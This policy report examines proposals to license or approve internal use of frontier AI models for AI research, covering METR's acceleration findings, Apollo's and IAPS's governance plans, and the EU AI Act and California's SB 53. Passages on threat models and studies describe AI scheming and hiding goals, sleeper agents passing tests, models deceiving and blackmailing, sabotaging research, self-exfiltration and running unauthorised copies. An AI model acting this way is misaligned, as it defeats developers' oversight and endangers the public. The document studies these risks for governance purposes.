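# Licensing and Approval Requirements for the Internal Use of AI in AI Research

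## Why some want permission required before AI is used for AI research

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, including for AI research. An approval requirement would forbid this research use until a named authority, most likely a government agency, had permitted it. A licence is a standing permission that can carry conditions and that the authority can revoke. The proposals concern the internal deployment of frontier models. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access.

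### What the models do in a laboratory

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks with little human direction. For example, it might test whether a change to the training method makes a small model learn faster. The agent writes the code for the change, runs and monitors the experiment, and fixes it if it crashes. It then judges from the results whether the change helped and picks the next thing to try.

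Agents are much better at some of these steps than at others. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives a detailed public account. In one coding example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days.

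To test how well its models can run experiments, Anthropic gives each new one the same code for training a small AI model and has it make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. These results are useful mainly for comparing models, because the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup.

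Judging results and choosing the next experiment are harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real sessions because the researcher had chosen poorly and gone off on a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the human's choice. It preferred the answers of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

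Agents have also run a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and tried again, and they closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents used a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

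OpenAI divides the work between people and AI in roughly the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

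### The feedback loop, and what a rule at release misses

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. It is called full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. If a new model lets a company do a year's research in eight months, the company builds its next model sooner. If that model is also a better researcher, the one after it takes even less time.

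Several things could slow the loop. When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall pace, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become one of its bottlenecks. Experiments also need chips, and good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Nobody yet knows whether the gains will outweigh these constraints, and much of the disagreement about how strict the rules should be stems from that uncertainty.

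Fortune (2026) reports that many safety researchers fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI abilities advance rapidly and alignment, the work of making models follow human intentions and values, fails to keep up. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound and become harder to understand as models build their successors. The main counterargument is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building one, though it adds that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

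Many company safety policies set their checks just before a model's public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, argues that this is not enough. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Cars can be crash-tested just before sale because the danger falls on the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A test before release does nothing about these dangers if staff have already been using the model for months.

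METR proposed fairly mild remedies. It asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what future models would be able to do, improve security and monitoring, and disclose more, but it did not call for an approval requirement. The argument for requiring approval adds a premise about the feedback loop in which models help build their successors. A company can switch off a model that turns out to be unsafe, but neither the company nor a regulator who learns of the problem afterwards can easily undo what the model has already contributed to its successor. Those who accept this premise want someone to be able to refuse permission before the model is used for AI research.

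Some supporters of a permission requirement run AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and has since proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A 2026 hacking incident strengthened the calls for limits. It involved AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR later investigated it. The main practical worry about any slowdown, which Anthropic also raises, is that it could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe.

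### Six kinds of rule

The proposals form a rough ladder, and it helps to picture each rule on the day that a new model finishes training.

| Rule | What the company must do that day | When the model may start on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Tell a regulator or the public the facts that the rule asks for | At once |
| Assess | Begin tests of whether the planned use is acceptably safe | When the assessment is complete |
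| Wait | Start the clock and keep the model away from work on future models | When the fixed period ends |
| Cap | Set up meters and limits, for example on computing power, running copies or unattended working time | At once, up to the limit |
| Obtain permission | Apply to the authority, with evidence, and keep the model out of research | When the authority agrees |
| Ban | Keep the model out of the forbidden research | Only if the law's conditions for lifting the ban come true |

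The order is only approximate, since a tight cap could restrict a company more than an authority that approves every application within a day. Permission differs from the other measures in who decides, and when. The company decides under a reporting requirement. With a waiting period or a cap, the decision belongs to whoever wrote the rule, who had to choose one number in advance for models that did not yet exist. An approval requirement has somebody outside the company examine the particular model and its proposed use, which is more flexible but requires far more work from the authority's staff.

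Lawmakers can combine the rules, for example by attaching a cap to a permission or by using a capability threshold, a measured level of ability, to decide which models need permission. Applicants would probably present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a given use is acceptably safe. The end of training is less definite than the table suggests, because companies keep adjusting a model after the main run. METR also pointed out that a model could misbehave during training.

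### How much of the research AI already does

The simplest measures count code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

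Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure would imply for research. If a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, standard economic models all show coding agents alone more than doubling a researcher's effective output. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and agents may write wordier code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

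In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had stronger doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

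OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

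These rates are estimates, and so are the hours of human effort used to sort the tasks into bands. The rates also count every task equally, so an agent could finish half of a researcher's tasks and leave the important half undone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. The rates can also change even if the agents don't, because researchers learn which tasks to hand over.

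None of this shows whether the models are improving faster. METR tried to measure that directly, at Anthropic's invitation, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

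The assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

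The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make part of the doubling an artefact, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

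METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in AI development, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back. It also quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

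Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the rate of capability progress implies a larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument treats capability as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old growth, and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling total growth requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*. That factor is 3 if the share was a half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds, which matches Cotra's original estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra later loosened the estimate to 2 to 3.

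Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, finding algorithms 2 to 3 times faster requires the square of that increase in labour, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The 4 to 9 range depends heavily on the equal weighting, since giving labour two-thirds of the weight would lower it to roughly 3 to 5.

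The relevant quantity for a permission rule is smaller than any of these estimates, because a company that could not use a new model for research would still have its previous one and would lose only the difference between them. But the estimates have led some forecasters to change their views substantially. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's numbers as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecasting model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown, and they want the industry to pause.

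Much of this would have been hard to see from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could instead be explained by one jump at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

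METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A UK House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, broadly accepted METR's findings but declined to give the committee the redacted evidence, and conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

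## Apollo Research's 2025 plan for governing internal deployment

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) three months after METR argued that AI models can endanger the public before release. The paper, whose first author is Charlotte Stix, covers the same problem at greater length. It starts from the expectation that companies will use the most advanced future systems in-house first. It finds that there appear to be no rules for such use, and it offers a first blueprint for them. Most of the blueprint's measures are ones companies would take themselves, and it would not give a government the power to refuse permission.

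### Apollo's definition and its two scenarios

Under Apollo's definition, a company deploys a system internally once it makes the system available for access or use exclusively inside its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same definition and distinguish internal deployment from development, when the system is not yet operational. On this reading, running a new model through a set of test questions is still development, while having it debug a training run is internal deployment.

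This definition covers far more than AI research. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk saying that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, would read every post and watch every video on the social network X, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. A permission rule limited to AI research would not cover this internal use, despite its large effects on the public.

In Apollo's first scenario, a company unknowingly uses a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, in its AI research. The system might write training code, produce training data or grade the next model's answers, and it could pass its goals on to its successor through any of these tasks. The misalignment becomes harder to detect as models take over more of the research. Apollo is especially concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues such goals while hiding them, because a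 scheming model would behave well whenever it expected a check.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) collects some evidence that this could happen. In 2024, researchers built "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests and then misbehaved under specific conditions. Anthropic later tested 16 leading models and found that all of them would deceive, and even blackmail, when this helped them reach their goals. Both experiments were staged, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in a company's daily research.

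In the second scenario, a company that alone controls very capable systems could gain great economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, even if its models are not misaligned. AI Frontiers describes one incentive to keep such systems internal, which is that competitors could use an automated AI researcher to catch up if the company sold it to them. Kwon and Casper add that an employee with the right permissions could use an internal system to cause harm. Limits on who may direct the model would help in such cases, as would making sure that outsiders know it exists. Tests for hidden goals would not help, because the model may be doing exactly what its users ask.

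### What other industries must get approved

Apollo also looks for lessons in other safety-critical industries, where regulators often step in long before a product reaches a customer. Others writing about internal AI systems do the same. METR compares AI developers with dangerous-pathogen researchers and nuclear technology developers, while Kwon and Casper compare them with nuclear operators and drug companies. US law treats pathogen research, nuclear technology and drug development as follows.

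| Activity | Who must agree first | Main evidence | What happens when the work changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping and studying the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check on each person with access | Plans for biosafety, security and accidents, and inspections | The laboratory applies to amend its registration beforehand, and a few types of experiment need their own approval |
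| Building and running a research reactor | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | An analysis of the design, the possible accidents and the operating limits | The operator may go ahead alone if the change meets set safety criteria |
| Giving an experimental drug to people | The Food and Drug Administration, which has 30 days to object, and an ethics board | Laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and the trial plan | The company files significant changes with the agency, and the ethics board must approve them |

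The pathogen rules are the closest match, because the danger arises in the laboratory even if nothing is ever sold. AI Frontiers makes the same point, noting that nobody exempts a pathogen laboratory for having no product on the market. The rules also suit work that changes daily, because a registration covers a place, a set of people and a described type of work, so scientists don't have to ask before each day's experiment. A short list of experiments needs separate approval, such as giving a microbe drug resistance that could make the disease harder to control. An AI version might license a company's research operation as a whole and require separate permission for, say, letting a model launch large training runs unattended.

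The comparison is weaker for deciding what to regulate. Officials can list dangerous microbes because scientists already know what those microbes do, whereas a company finds out what a new model can do by running it. Both can be copied after a theft, since microbes multiply and a thief needs only a trace. But a stolen model can be sent across the world over a network, and the recipient doesn't need a specialised laboratory to handle it.

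Nuclear law offers the most useful precedent for regulating software that changes every day. A reactor operator may change equipment or procedures without prior approval if, among other conditions, the change raises the likelihood of an accident no more than minimally and creates no new type of accident. The operator records the reasoning and reports the change later. An AI company could similarly update a model within limits a regulator had approved, and apply again only to go beyond them. But reactor engineers can estimate how a new valve affects the risk of an accident, while AI researchers have no comparable calculation for another week of training. The company would have to rely on its own judgement, which would be biased by its usual desire to go ahead.

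Drug law gives less support for controlling in-house use, because the approval requirement begins when people are about to take the drug. Until then, company chemists can usually make and study it without the agency's permission. The US law on new industrial chemicals gives even less support. Manufacturers must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before commercial production, but small quantities for supervised research are exempt. Such exemptions make sense when small amounts of a substance in a laboratory rarely threaten anyone outside. Whether internal AI use should be exempt depends on whether METR is right that a powerful model can harm the public from inside the company, which comparisons with other industries can't settle.

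### The recommendations, from reporting to permission

Apollo recommends five kinds of measures. One is for companies to extend their safety policies to internal use, with tests for scheming and ways to control a model that schemes. This is a form of assessment, which falls between reporting and permission. It would delay a model's use only if the company had committed to wait for the results and not to use the model if they were bad.

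Governments have started to work on tests of this kind. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute simulates the inside of an AI company to see how a model behaves when it helps with safety research. A simulation lets assessors watch for sabotage without risking real research. However, the sleeper-agent experiments suggest that a model could behave well in the simulation and badly under conditions the assessors hadn't thought to include.

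Apollo also wants internal usage policies that would set out which employees and which other AI systems may use a model, for what purposes and with what permissions. Under these policies, the company itself could refuse access. A team that wanted to use a new model to write training code might have to wait, but the company's leadership could still change the policy.

To enforce such policies, Apollo proposes an oversight structure inside the company. Of its proposals, this is the closest to an approval requirement, particularly if the overseers see a safety case before a model goes into use and can reject it. The protection it gives depends on who appoints the overseers and whether executives can overrule them. A company's own board also gives the public little assurance in the second scenario, because the people gaining power may be running the company.

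Apollo also recommends targeted transparency, a form of reporting in which companies would give selected outsiders, including governments, important information about their internal systems, such as what the systems can do and how the company keeps them safe. Apollo suggests that governments could offer incentives in return, such as access to energy or help with security. Officials would learn that a powerful system existed, which is valuable in itself, but this measure alone would not let them order the company to stop using it.

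Finally, Apollo recommends that companies and governments make joint disaster plans to limit the damage if a system escapes control. These plans are not on the ladder because they don't affect when a company may start using a model.

After a new model finishes training, a company following the whole plan would test it, decide who may use it, submit the decision to its own overseers and inform some outsiders. If all the tests went well, the model could start on AI research without government approval. Apollo's later work had a similar emphasis. *Our current governance efforts* describes public communication focused particularly on transparency, as well as a memorandum arguing that the EU AI Act should cover internal deployment.

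### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposals

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* by Acharya and Delaney. They give much more weight than Apollo to outside attackers, including foreign states, who might steal, misuse or sabotage a model. METR had warned of sabotage and escape, and Acharya and Delaney add the danger that a misaligned model runs unauthorised copies of itself on the company's own servers. They recommend security practices modelled on those in nuclear and biological research. They also want the US government to evaluate more internal systems and to share intelligence that helps companies defend themselves.

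The same two researchers wrote the AI Frontiers article, which describes the security requirements in more detail. It uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 1 keeps out hobby hackers and level 5 withstands the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. The researchers write that level 5 is too expensive for any single company and that isolated networks would also slow research.

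AI Frontiers goes further than Apollo in some ways. It calls for the government to make companies disclose information about their most capable internal systems, how they use them, and their security plans. It also calls for standards that become stricter as models become more capable, with no exemption for internal models. It suggests that key staff at some companies might need security clearances. A clearance is a government permission for a person rather than a model, much like the FBI checks in pathogen laboratories.

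In other ways, the plan is less demanding. It would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run its tests earlier, but those tests were voluntary, so they gave no one the power to refuse approval. According to the plan, the months between internal use and release could also be useful, because security firms could find and fix software flaws before attackers got access to similarly capable models. A rule that barred all internal use of new models would delay this work too, unless it exempted defenders.

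A follow-up, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, 2026), is more precise about timing. It proposes a risk report whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. The company would have to argue that the deployment is safe, and would consider the means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaviour by the AI and misuse by insiders. For a misbehaving model, these correspond roughly to its capabilities, any harmful tendencies, and its access and supervision.

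IAPS would send most of the insider-threat information to regulators in confidence, since publishing a company's weak points could help people exploit them. This proposal combines reporting with assessment. It has a clearer trigger than a general transparency duty, but the company can still proceed without anyone accepting its argument.

### Objections and replies

Kwon and Casper raise several difficulties with regulating internal systems, which also apply to Apollo's plan. One is that internal systems may have no release date at which to check them. Companies can keep training them, connect them to other tools and produce new variants without announcing a version. A safety assessment from March may therefore be a poor guide to the system staff are using in May.

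Regulators could respond by checking at intervals and after any large change, as Delaney's trigger would require. They could also examine the whole company instead of a single model. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to do this by periodically assessing each company's risk of losing control of its AI. This makes small updates easier to handle. But the risk could rise between assessments, so a permission based on them would need to limit what the company could change in the meantime.

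Kwon and Casper also question whether anyone can say where an internal system begins and ends. An AI research agent might call on other models, edit the code they depend on and start training runs that change how they behave later. Approving each model separately could miss dangers that come from the combination. Apollo's usage policies partly address this by specifying what a model may do and which other systems may use it. One similar remedy would be to follow pathogen law, which licenses the laboratory and its working practices along with the pathogen.

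Secrecy is a more basic problem. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators need information to oversee internal systems but can get it only if they already have oversight powers. An unreleased model doesn't attract users, journalists and independent researchers as a released one does, and it may be unknown outside the company. They point out that nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. Apollo's transparency measures would be a start, but if companies choose what to disclose, those with the most to hide can withhold it. Mandatory reporting would help more, even for people who ultimately want an approval requirement, because an authority has to know that a model exists before it can decide whether to approve it.

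Outsiders given more access could leak trade secrets, and helping them takes up the time of staff who know the systems best. Companies can reduce these problems by giving each assessor only part of the information, using tools that allow tests without handing over the model, and appointing someone to deal with requests. These precautions don't remove the conflict between secrecy and outside checking, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

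Apollo's reliance on companies to supervise themselves is harder to defend. Companies can adopt the measures without waiting for legislation, and their staff understand the systems better than officials do. But AI Frontiers gives reasons to doubt that companies will do enough on their own. Security is expensive, some of its benefits go to competitors, and it takes so long to build that a company that waits for a crisis may act too late. A serious internal review that delays a profitable model has much the same problems. A company that adopted Apollo's plan in full could lose ground to one that ignored it, and only a rule that applied to both would prevent this.

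Compulsory rules could also go too far. AI Frontiers cites nuclear power, where regulation became so strict after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 that construction of new US plants stalled until 2013. It concludes that governments should set moderate rules early, before an accident creates pressure for crippling ones. Opponents of licensing could instead conclude from the same history that an authority with the power to withhold permission may do so for decades.

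A strict approval requirement could hinder safety work, because a company has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Nuclear law allows a licence for low-power testing, at no more than 1% of a reactor's full output, before full operation. An AI rule could likewise permit tests in an isolated environment while barring the model from real research. Kwon and Casper's distinction between development and deployment would then have legal consequences, and companies would have an incentive to describe as much of their work as possible as testing.

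## What the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 already require

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a company to get permission before it uses a new model for AI research. The EU AI Act exempts development work such as testing, but applies once a company puts an AI system into service. It is unclear whether giving a new model to the company's own researchers counts as putting it into service. SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, expressly covers internal use, but mainly requires companies to describe and report what they do.

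### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can do many kinds of task. A system is the tool built around it, such as a coding agent with access to a company's servers. The Act covers systems that a company places on the EU market or puts into service there, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. A company that never releases a model therefore has an obvious argument that the rules for models don't apply.

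Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the Act nevertheless covers most internal use. Pistillo accepts that the question is open, as did Apollo Research's 2025 summary of an earlier version, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*. The argument starts with systems. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act's definition of a system doesn't distinguish between users inside and outside the company, and the company can be based anywhere. On this reading, an American company that builds a research agent puts it into service on the day its staff in Dublin get access.

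Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but not to override them. A model can do little AI research without tools, computing power and access to code, so nearly every research use would involve a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

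An AI agent that runs on American computers and serves only American staff might still fall under the EU AI Act. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies when the output of their system "is used in the Union". In Pistillo's example, a company runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with staff who use them in the EU. A memo on a better training method might be enough to bring the system under the Act. Pistillo doesn't argue that a successor model is itself an output of the agent that helped build it. If a court took that view, selling the successor in the EU could bring the agent under the Act wherever it had run.

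### The research exemptions and the case against coverage

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Suppose researchers use a finished model, A, to write the training code for its successor, B. Their work on B is exempt until B goes into service. But on Pistillo's reading, their use of A is not exempt, even though it is research, because A is already in service.

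It is not entirely clear when a model in development stops being exempt from the EU AI Act. Pistillo thinks the exemption in Article 2(8) could cover everything from early experiments to the final stages of training, or only part of that. A model can also be in use while it is still in development. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training.

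A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 contrasts this with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a deliberately flawed model that researchers train in order to study deception, but not an agent that makes better use of the chips in commercial training runs.

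The analogy is weak, partly for reasons Pistillo gives. Scale may be a poor test, because pure science can also be enormous, as with the Large Hadron Collider. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work, and that broader reading would suit an AI company much better. Purpose is also hard to judge, because a learning method that began as basic science may end up in the next product. The exemption may be easiest to claim for a model that a company trained only to do AI research, since a model also built to sell would not qualify. Supporters of an approval requirement worry most about these research-only models.

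The best argument against coverage comes from Recital 97 itself. It exempts, "in any case", a company's own model used in "purely internal processes", provided those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote. A company could argue that the new model was not essential because it would have built its next product without it, only more slowly. Article 3(63) also supports the company's case, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. Under a plausible reading of these provisions, a model used for AI research and never released falls outside the rules for models.

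On the other side, Pistillo points out that the European Commission's guidelines include use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. A company whose products are AI models would also struggle to argue that building models is incidental to its business. Kwon and Casper largely follow Pistillo, but note that nobody has tested these boundaries. Whether internal use counts may depend on how a court reads "essential".

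Even if the EU AI Act's rules for AI systems cover a company's internal use, the company could still avoid most of the burden if the rules for models do not. Its main duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI research is not on that list. The duties that deal with catastrophic risk apply to models.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Those duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet the duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

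The Code's list of sources of systemic risk includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development", so signatories must test the models it covers for these capabilities. They must also submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to Pistillo, the report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

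Measure 4.2 is the closest thing to an approval requirement. Signatories may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The company makes that finding itself, with no outside authority to satisfy, and Measure 4.1 lets it define the levels of risk and the criteria for accepting them. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could describe its own offices as a lower-risk setting and use weaker safeguards there.

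They also expect the AI Office to receive only the company's general safety framework for a model that stays internal, because Model Reports are due when a company places a model on the market. But they consider building a model into an in-house system to be placing it on the market. If they are right, the Model Report should be due as well.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching them since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) but did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). The amendments left Article 2(1)(a) unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline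 Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it is still unclear whether the Act covers internal use. If it does, the AI Office alone would oversee an in-house research agent that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with clearer powers to inspect it remotely or on site (Orrick, 2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can examine a model. Officials can demand as much access as the company's employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. They can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, which would matter little to a company that never planned to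 release it. These powers are strong, but a company can go ahead without waiting for the Commission to decide whether to use them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 explicitly names internal use, which avoids much of the European argument. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its duties on internal use apply only to large developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company can therefore be covered without releasing its best model. But a well-funded start-up with no product to sell would not be a large developer, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models.

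A large developer must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. The law also leaves the choice of tests and the acceptable level of risk to the company.

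SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Unlike the European Code, SB 53 doesn't list automated AI research as a source of risk. If a company discovered that a new model would double the speed of its research, it would not have to report this unless it also foresaw that this could lead to such an incident.

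Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal for submitting these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

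The theft of a model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to injury, death or a catastrophe. But a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger a report before it does any harm, provided that the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model caught sabotaging its successor's training might well meet these conditions.

SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to reject a company's risk assessment, demand the data behind it or stop the company from using the model. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to file a required document, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that honestly reports a serious risk and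 follows its own framework complies with the law, even if the framework is weak.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were tougher. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists changes that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with holding companies to their own commitments but argues that transparency alone is not enough.

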